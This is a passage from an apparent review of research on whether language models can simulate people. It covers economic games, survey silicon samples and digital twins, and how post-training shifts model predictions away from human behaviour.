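The choice of model can even determine which standard the results support. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues gave three small open models the games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona festival had played in 2014. In each game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. The experimenters varied S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which makes 121 games, including many prisoner's dilemmas.

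Each model played every game 20 times, without a persona. The table compares cooperation rates across the 121 games.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Mean squared difference from people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 |
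| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 0.096 | – |

Llama's play was closest to people's, and Qwen's was closest to equilibrium. Llama's correlation of 0.89 with human play is not much higher than the 0.78 for equilibrium play. Almost any agent that responds to the payoffs will cooperate more in the games where people do. The squared differences separate the models better. Taking their square roots, Llama typically missed the human cooperation rate by about 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for the equilibrium.

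Even this match took a lot of work. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after they repeatedly rewrote the instructions, asked for long answers with guided reasoning, and used Qwen to discard answers that contained mathematical errors or contradictions. They compare this filter to an attention check for human participants. But some people play after miscalculating, and the filtered answers cannot reproduce that part of human behavior.

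The match also may not extend to related games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small project from a US high school, tested the same Llama and Qwen models and three others in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. None matched the human cooperation rate. When opponents changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models exceeded 80%. The prompts and payoffs were different, so this does not contradict the Barcelona comparison, but it does show that Llama is not consistently human-like.

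Cera Palatsi and colleagues doubt that recall explains their result, because the three models learned from similar text yet played differently. They also had Llama play 320 games with payoffs that the festival visitors never faced. The answers to those games could not have been in the training data, but the study has no human results to compare with Llama's. The researchers preregistered a design for testing people on these games, which would be a much better test than the original 121 games.

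### When averages hide the players

The original Barcelona experiment shows how much an average can conceal. Its researchers sorted the visitors into five types, each with a simple rule:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 |
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T |
| Trustful | 17% | always |
| Undefined | 12% | at random |

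If S is 3 and T is 8, optimists and trustful players cooperate, along with roughly half of the undefined group, for a total of 43%. If S is 8 and T is 13, pessimists cooperate instead of optimists, and the total is 44%. The total barely changes, although about 40% of the players make a different choice. A population of identical agents that cooperated at random 43% or 44% of the time would reproduce both totals but not the behavior of any individual player.

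*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of failure in a much larger game. Its benchmark was a human experiment in which hundreds of people each occupied a position in a network and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. One network was a grid of 625 positions with four neighbors each, and the other had 604 positions with 2 to 16 neighbors each. The researchers put a language model in each position and showed it what each neighbor had done and earned in the previous round.

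Llama 4 was chosen from nine open models tried on the grid because its overall cooperation rate was closest to people's, so its result is the best of nine attempts, not a typical one. It reproduced the broad course of the original experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then leveled off, and the finding that the shape of the network made little difference.

The individual simulated players were less realistic. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between players of 17 percentage points. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On the irregular network, their spread was about right, but their distribution was farther from the human one (a Wasserstein distance of 0.091) than that of identical coin-flippers who cooperated at the human average rate (0.074). The coin-flippers have no strategy, although this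 baseline had the advantage of using the human average.

The simulated players also responded to their neighbors differently than people did. People became more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had just cooperated, and their response depended on whether they themselves had cooperated or defected. The models' likelihood of cooperating often changed more sharply with their neighbors' behavior. On the grid, models that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the models with players that chose at random, which reduced some of the errors but did not correct how the models responded to their neighbors.

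A model can follow the wrong rule and still produce the right average. Suppose people cooperate 50% of the time in friendly neighborhoods and 30% in hostile ones, while a model cooperates 80% and 0%. If the two kinds of neighborhood are equally common, people and the model both average 40%. If a policy then makes every neighborhood friendly, people will cooperate 50% of the time, but the model predicts 80%. The model's errors canceled only because of the original mix of neighborhoods, so the match disappears when a researcher simulates a change in that mix.

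### Holding one strategy

Models can also answer a single question as people do but play a long game differently. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then reduce their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

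The largest model nevertheless responded realistically when Teo told it the others' average contribution and asked for its own. For each extra token in that average, it added 0.47 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 among people who match others' contributions. But this did not produce the decline in contributions seen among people over repeated rounds.

Teo's explanation is that the models are static level-k players. They pick a depth of reasoning suited to the general kind of game and keep it, without revising their beliefs as they play. In support, the largest model contributed more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length, but almost never cut its contribution in a round it knew was the last. This evidence is only behavioral, so it cannot establish how the model makes its choices. The explanation may also apply mainly to smaller models, since Affonso found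 that more capable ones do defect in the last round of a fixed-length game.

In the beauty contest, human guesses cluster around several depths of reasoning. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, only spread its guesses around one depth. Combining models with different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Researchers may therefore get more realistic variety by using different agents than by adding randomness to one. However, a similar spread does not mean that the agents have the same mix of types as the people.

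### Steadier, but not always better

People vary from one decision to the next as well as from one another. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as sellers in 60 rounds of a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is greater. If no bid reaches the reserve, the seller earns nothing. For each model, the researchers created 40 agents with the demographic profiles of real participants.

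Average profits were almost the same, at 32.8 per round for people and 33.0 to 34.5 for the models, but their reserve prices differed. The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. People also kept raising their reserve as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' reserves settled between 20 and 26. With many bidders, competition usually sets the price, so sellers with very different reserves can earn similar amounts.

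Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximizing behavior. Auction theory suggests that this is too generous. A seller with no costs should set a reserve r that satisfies

r = (1 − F(r)) ÷ f(r)

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at r or less, and f(r) is the corresponding density. The number of bidders does not appear, so people are wrong to raise their reserve as it grows. But for the two distributions of bidder values in the experiment, the best reserves are about 42 and 63, well above the models' averages of 16 to 23.

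The mistake costs most when there is only one bidder, who pays the reserve. GPT-4o consistently set the reserve far too low in that case, with an average of 2. Under the distribution with lower values, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5.

The models did better in the newsvendor problem, where a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Their orders stayed close to the most profitable quantity, while people's fluctuated widely and often missed it. This steadiness led to sounder decisions than people's but made the models less faithful to human behavior.

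Feng and colleagues showed each model the first 30 auction rounds of a real person and asked it to continue in the same way. This halved the gap between the model's prices and that person's later ones, from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest difference between two cumulative distributions) of 0.62 to 0.31. The models' prices became about twice as varied by the researchers' measure, but still less so than people's.

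The person's history had a similar effect when the researchers asked the model to maximize profit and use that history only as background. They tested two versions of this task, one of which also explained the optimal strategy, and in both the distance from the person's prices was still only about 0.40. A developer who gives a delegate its owner's past decisions may therefore pass on the owner's habits, even when telling it to make the most profitable choice.

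## What survey samples and digital twins reproduce

Companies that sell simulated people mostly sell their answers to survey questions, which cover a much wider range of subjects than laboratory games do. The evidence from surveys resembles the evidence from games. Simulated respondents can come close to the overall human results on familiar questions, but they often exaggerate the differences between groups, and their answers vary too little within each group. They are weakest at predicting how a particular person will answer.

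### How the samples are made

Making a silicon sample takes four steps:

1. The researcher chooses sets of attributes, such as sex, age, education and party, often copying them from real respondents to an existing survey.
2. A program turns each set into a persona prompt.
3. The program adds a survey question with its possible answers, and the model picks one.
4. The program repeats this for every persona and question, and stores the results in the same form as a real survey.

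Readers of the results rarely see how the questions are asked in the third step. Most researchers ask each question separately, so a simulated person's answer about church attendance cannot depend on an earlier answer about belief in God. Kumagae and Kaneko instead included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in each prompt.

A digital twin replaces the short persona with a long record of one real person. The underlying model usually stays the same, and the record goes at the start of the prompt. In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project. The interviewer asked for the person's life story and views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate someone, the researchers put that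 person's whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate them.

### What the 85% divides

The best-known result about digital twins is a normalized accuracy of 85%, from the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). This figure is the twins' raw accuracy on 177 questions from the General Social Survey (68.85%) divided by the participants' own consistency (81.25%). Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 71%, so the interviews added 14 percentage points.

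The gain may have arisen because the interviews had already covered the survey questions. In the revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues searched for such overlaps and removed 27 questions. They estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Inferring answers this way is legitimate, but it works only if the interview touched on something relevant.

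Much shorter records gave nearly the same accuracy. Removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered it to 68.7%. Park and two coauthors are cofounders of Simile. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Columbia test

Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins on questions further from the data used to build them in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The 19 new studies involved 1,784 participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 acted as each participant's twin and answered the same questions, using a record of that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

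The table compares these twins with simpler alternatives. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, and the correlation is the item-level kind.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score under the same formula. The model achieved 0.105 of that gain without any information about the person. Accuracy was only 0.002 higher with the full record than with the 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

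The full record improved the correlation more, so it helped the model rank people even though it hardly brought its answers closer to theirs. But the correlation was still weak at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, a shorter summary of each record, and different amounts of randomness, and the highest correlation from any of these was 0.232.

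The twins' errors are only partly due to the model. The researchers gave the same personal records to XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, and trained it on real answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people's answers. The language model was given none of these answers, yet the twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. The records took participants nearly two and a half hours to provide, but they evidently contain little information about how someone will react to an unfamiliar article or job advertisement.

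This helps explain why Park and colleagues' results look so much better. They predicted answers to standard questions about people's backgrounds and opinions, and the interviews often contained relevant facts. Scoring also explains part of the difference. Their high personality correlations compare traits within each person, while Peng and colleagues compare people on each question. A buyer who wants to know which customers will choose a new product needs evidence that compares people.

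### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins differed from the people they were modeled on. They looked for these patterns after seeing that the twins' accuracy was disappointing, so the list is exploratory.

The first is that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the answer of the person it was modeled on, but by only 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information.

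The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins given only the 14 demographic facts. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly what kind of person had given the 500 answers.

Third, the errors fell unevenly. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

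The fourth distortion is a consistent slant in the twins' answers. Compared with the answers of the people they were modeled on, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and less objection to hiring by algorithm. They also showed less use of Netflix and TikTok.

Finally, the twins were more rational than the people they were modeled on, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions. They also did not show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option to a menu changes people's choice among the existing ones. They did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment, but not in a new one. This is probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment, so a test that uses only famous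 biases would overstate how human the twins are.

Later work has reduced some of these problems. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a person's interview and survey answers, its answers matched that person's 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. When given only demographic facts, it matched the simulation more often (75%) than the person (61%). The interview and survey answers closed 46% to 64% of the gap between demographic simulations and people on seven of eight measures of distortion, but made no measurable difference on the eighth, hyper-rationality.

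Park and colleagues measured hyper-rationality in economic games by how strongly choices favored the option that earns the most money. This tendency is different from knowing more facts, and a person who gives money away is not making a mistake. It still made the simulations less faithful to human behavior. Their average error in the games was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average human choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. A two-hour interview may show what someone values but not what they do when money is at stake.

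### Groups that are too different

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published its own test of digital twins on September 30, 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

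These two errors can have the same cause. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. If every simulated person gives their group's most likely answer, support is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Overall support is still 50%, which is correct. The simulated answers also match individual people's answers 60% of the time, compared with 52% if they were drawn at random in each group's actual proportions. A researcher who checks only overall support and individual accuracy would miss the problem.

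Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a less extreme version of this in European data. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The models then answered 15 attitude questions. Among people, the attributes in the description accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. The other 81% came from disagreement among people with similar descriptions and any inconsistency in their answers. The same attributes produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's.

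Despite this, the models' answers varied less overall than people's. Calculated from the study's figures, total variance was about 89% of the human value for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5-mini. The models exaggerated the differences between people with different descriptions but left out much of the disagreement among people who share one, so the criticisms that models vary too little and that they exaggerate group differences can both be correct.

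The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's, well below the roughly 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) that a perfect forecast from the description alone would reach. The models also relied on only part of the description. Personal values accounted for over half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in people's. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the description, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

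In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's simulated answers. They also compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on US social attitudes, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on questions from the World Values Survey. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest model.

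Chen and colleagues found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. A team that used the simulated answers to target the most favorable group would have chosen the wrong one in half of the US cases and most of the international ones.

Models can also understate differences between groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. On some questions about access to services, they erased real differences. Assigning every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The errors were largest for disadvantaged groups, such as racial and ethnic minorities and people with less education, lower incomes or no work, some of whom are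 also hard to reach with surveys.

### Answers that do not add up to a person

A simulated sample can match the human totals on every question and still combine the answers into respondents unlike the real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap detects this mismatch. As on the World Values Survey, the models did no better on 100 questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies than a baseline that draws each answer independently from the human totals. The baseline scored 1.25 and the six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, where 1 is as good as a second sample of real people.

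Kumagae and Kaneko then corrected the models' answers so that the totals for each question matched the human ones. This improved the scores on the World Values Survey, lowering them to between 1.13 and 1.15. A simple statistical model given the human totals and the correlations between pairs of questions still did better, scoring 1.04.

The models failed in two ways. Some, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced respondents who clustered around typical sets of answers, so unusual people had no close match. Others, including GPT-5.4 nano on the election survey, produced respondents whose combinations of answers were unlike those of anyone in the human sample. Simulating more people improved coverage only slowly. By a rough extrapolation, three of the models would need at least 500,000 simulated people to cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people would.

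Simulated people can also be too consistent. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among people and 0.36 in simulations based on demographic facts. The correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among people and 0.57 in these simulations. Real conservatives and liberals often hold some views that do not fit the label, more often than simulated ones do. Adding interviews and survey answers to the simulations reduced their two correlations to 0.21 and 0.38.

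Repeating a simulation does not supply the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same simulated respondents again, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that descriptions leave unexplained. Two runs of a silicon sample can therefore agree closely with each other while both disagree with the population, so only new human data can establish whether the method is right.

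*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that choices about how to generate a silicon sample can dramatically change estimates of even simple effects. Some setups that did better on one feature of the data did worse on another. A researcher who tries many setups and reports the best may have found one that works only on the test questions.

### Totals, rankings and experiments

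Simulations do better when errors about individuals matter little. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports experiments for Verasight in which a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party people will support for Congress. These are among the most frequently polled questions in the country. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points.

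Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4, because a larger sample averages out chance differences between respondents. But it would not reduce a bias that all the simulated respondents share. Although each of Peng and colleagues' studies had hundreds of digital twins, the twins' average answers were off by about as much as the average of ten real people would be.

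Upcoming elections test models on results they cannot have memorized. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic polls of 14 Senate races had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The synthetic polls still had some value, since their typical error was only about 30% larger than that of the polling averages, which also missed by a lot.

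The best commercial evidence concerns product rankings. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive of 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The researchers had models describe their reactions in their own words, then converted the text into ratings by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated ratings reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce it themselves. A ranking stays correct even if the model overrates every product by the same amount, and differences between individuals largely average out.

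Treatment effects have a similar advantage. Peng and colleagues accept that language models can reproduce the direction of experimental effects, citing Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues among others. In the first version of Park and colleagues' study, the correlation between simulated and human effects across five experiments was 0.98. One experiment had an effect more than ten times as large as any other, and without it the correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.75. In the revised version, the correlation was 0.92 and did not depend on such an extreme effect, although the simulated effects were still far too large.

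One of the five experiments also shows that a significant effect in a simulation may not exist in people. The human participants showed no significant effect (d = 0.04). Simulations based on demographic facts or short self-descriptions produced significant positive effects, and simulations based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Only the simulations that included interviews matched the human result.

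Suchecki and Florès set roughly the same limits. They support using synthetic respondents to explore the likely direction of opinion, test questionnaires before real people see them, and compare broad segments of a population. The last use is harder to defend, since Chen and colleagues found that models often pick the wrong segment. A company could reasonably use a simulation to narrow 50 product ideas to ten and then ask real customers about those ten. The evidence does not support using a simulation to estimate how many customers will buy a product or what a small minority thinks.

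Peng and colleagues mention proposals for digital twins that negotiate, work or date on a person's behalf. These twins would need to match the individual, and the evidence for that kind of fidelity is the weakest. A twin whose answers barely differ from those of someone with the same demographics would often misrepresent the person it acts for. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisors than as copies. Perfect factual knowledge made the twins worse at imitating the people they were modeled on, but it would be an advantage in an advisor.

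## How assistant training changes the match

Most of the simulated people described so far ran on post-trained models, which are easier to use and are often the only version a company sells. Base models learn from text in which people haggle, hold grudges and make mistakes. Post-training then moves them toward the answers that developers want from an assistant. People are often impatient and wrong but may want an assistant to be patient and correct, so training that improves a model as an assistant can also make it less accurate at simulating people.

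Post-training usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second program learns to predict these preferences and gives the model a numerical reward for each answer. Direct preference optimization leaves out the second program and trains the model directly on the comparisons. For reasoning models, developers also reward correct solutions to problems.

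### How a reward tilts the probabilities

In its standard form, reward training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, no small change in the probability of an answer y can improve the total, so

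r(y) − β (ln [π(y) ÷ π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where r(y) is the reward for y and λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp[r(y) ÷ β] ÷ Z

where Z also makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Researchers call this an exponential tilt.

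Suppose 70% of people forgive an opponent who cheats them and 30% retaliate, and a base model has learned these frequencies exactly. Raters prefer the forgiving answer, so its reward is one point higher. Training multiplies the initial 70-to-30 odds of forgiving by exp(1 ÷ β). The table shows the result for three values of β, with the expected log loss on the same people's choices.

| | Lets it pass | Retaliates | Log loss |
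|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| β = 1 | 86% | 14% | 0.70 |
| β = 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 0.91 |
| β = 0.25 | 99% | 1% | 1.46 |

Retaliation almost disappears from the model's predictions, although nearly a third of people still retaliate. The most likely answer stays the same, so an evaluator who checks only that answer would miss the change. If 70% of people retaliated instead, the same reward with β = 1 would raise the predicted rate of forgiveness from 30% to 54%, making the model's most likely answer wrong as well.

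Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, worked out when such training preserves human behavior. If the original model already matches people, any reward that differs between answers moves it away from them. If the original model is wrong, a reward can correct it, but the correction is exact only if

r(y) = β ln [p(y) ÷ π₀(y)] + c

where p(y) is the share of people who give answer y and c is any constant. For example, if the base model forgives 90% of the time and people forgive 70% of the time, the reward for retaliating would have to be 1.35β higher than the reward for forgiving. Raters have no reason to choose rewards this way. A reward can still help by luck, for instance if the base model answers too randomly and raters prefer the answer that most people give.

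Training data could also explain the loss of fidelity, since developers often post-train models on text generated by other models. Yuan and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiments by training Qwen and Llama models only on answers that people wrote on Reddit and Stack Exchange. When they gave more weight to popular answers, the models matched people's preferences better but predicted unseen human answers worse than models trained with equal weights. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also made these predictions worse, and shuffling the weights at random among the answers to each question did so in all 40 runs.

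### Predicting moves in long games

The largest test of this effect in games is by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions by people in four kinds of multi-round game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer.
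- In persuasion, a seller who may lie recommends products over 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price, and the person can accept, refuse or trade with someone else.
- In the repeated matrix games, the person plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

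The participants played against language models or against moves computed in advance using one. In the first three games they did not know this, and in the matrix games they knew only that it was possible.

Shapira and colleagues had the models predict people's decisions rather than play the games themselves. They gave each model the rules, the person's role and the full history of the game up to a decision. The prompt ended with an unfinished line of code, so that the next word had to be the decision. They read off the probability the model assigned to each possible word. If a model gave 54% to "accept" and 36% to "reject", they divided 0.54 by the total of 0.90 to get a predicted 60% chance of acceptance. In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated more strongly with what people did won the comparison.

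The table gives the results, including two further tests on single decisions.

| Task | Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
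| Lotteries | about 30,000 | 28 | 62 |

In multi-round games, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, or nearly ten for each loss. The ratio is this high partly because the researchers excluded pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the decision words, or neither model's correlation reached 0.3. With all 480 comparisons included, base models won 380 to 100, a smaller but still large advantage. Many of the models come from the same few developers, so the comparisons are not independent and the study's significance tests overstate the certainty of the result.

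The chat format does not explain the difference. Base models won about five times as often as they lost, whether both models received plain text or the post-trained model's chat format. Changing the instructions did not remove their advantage either. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. Their advantage was larger among bigger models, although the largest in the study had only 72 billion parameters. The study could not include the leading commercial models because their base versions are not public.

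Even the more accurate models predicted people's decisions only moderately well. In bargaining, predictions from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, among the highest of any model, compared with −0.03 for the post-trained version. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 0.39 and −0.27, so the larger post-trained model tended to predict acceptance when people refused.

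### Where post-trained models won

The results reversed for single decisions. The 2,416 computer-generated matrix games each had two players, who chose once between two actions. In the lotteries, people chose between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7, with small consolation prizes. For example, post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with people's lottery choices from 0.19 to 0.67.

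Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by how closely people follow game theory's equilibrium predictions. In the one-shot games, those predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, 0.41 with the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 with the base models'. A model closer to equilibrium should therefore predict people better in these games, and worse in long games where people retaliate and build reputations. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because post-trained models also beat the base models 57 to 14 on the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where people often cooperate even though the equilibrium is to defect.

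The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence from long games. The base model predicted lottery choices better in 21 of the 32 pairs of Qwen models, which make up over a quarter of the sample. The one-shot result is hard to check. The study lists correlations for individual models on these games between −0.13 and 0.16, all too low to pass the filter used for the long games, and Shapira and colleagues do not explain how 71 pairs remained.

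A similar reversal appeared in the first round of the long games, before the players had any history. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Of these leads, only the one in bargaining is larger than chance could easily produce. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

The change after the first round suggests that post-trained models make worse use of what a particular person has already done. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Spectrum Tuning*. They gave base and post-trained versions of three models a series of examples from a single source, such as one person's survey answers, and had the models predict the next one. Post-training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, where the examples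 only show what kind of answer is wanted, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

One of these tasks was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of their earlier answers. Post-training lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The model was wrong about as often as before, but it assigned much higher probability to its wrong answers.

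Training can also weaken a model's response to explicit instructions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favor one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the favored side on nearly every new question. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer belonged to which side, so it was rarely refusing the instruction. A weaker penalty for departing from the original model made this loss of responsiveness worse, as the tilt formula would suggest. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training has many goals, so the experiment shows that such training can have this effect but doesn't measure how far it has occurred in products.

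### Twenty-six million responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of human behavior than economic games. It uses Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The tasks include slot-machine games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, so a model predicting the fiftieth response has the instructions and the first 49 responses in its prompt.

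The researchers calculated each model's log loss on people's responses. They expressed the difference between the post-trained and base versions in standard deviations (Cohen's d) and averaged it across experiments. Post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison:

| Type of post-training | Average increase in log loss (d) |
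|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

These effects are consistent but small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The gap in how well base models and versions trained to follow instructions predict people has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now reduces the base model's ability to predict people by more than it used to. Because the base models improved over the same generations, the newest post-trained models do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

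Post-training can make a model overconfident, as in the example of the forgiving player, but it can also change which choice the model predicts. Binz and colleagues tested for this change on a subset of tasks with a fixed set of options by counting how often each model's most likely answer was the one the person gave. Post-training lowered this accuracy, which it could not have done by changing only the models' confidence. Further training does not always make predictions worse. For example, Centaur, which researchers trained on people's choices in experiments, predicted people better than its base version even on new tasks.

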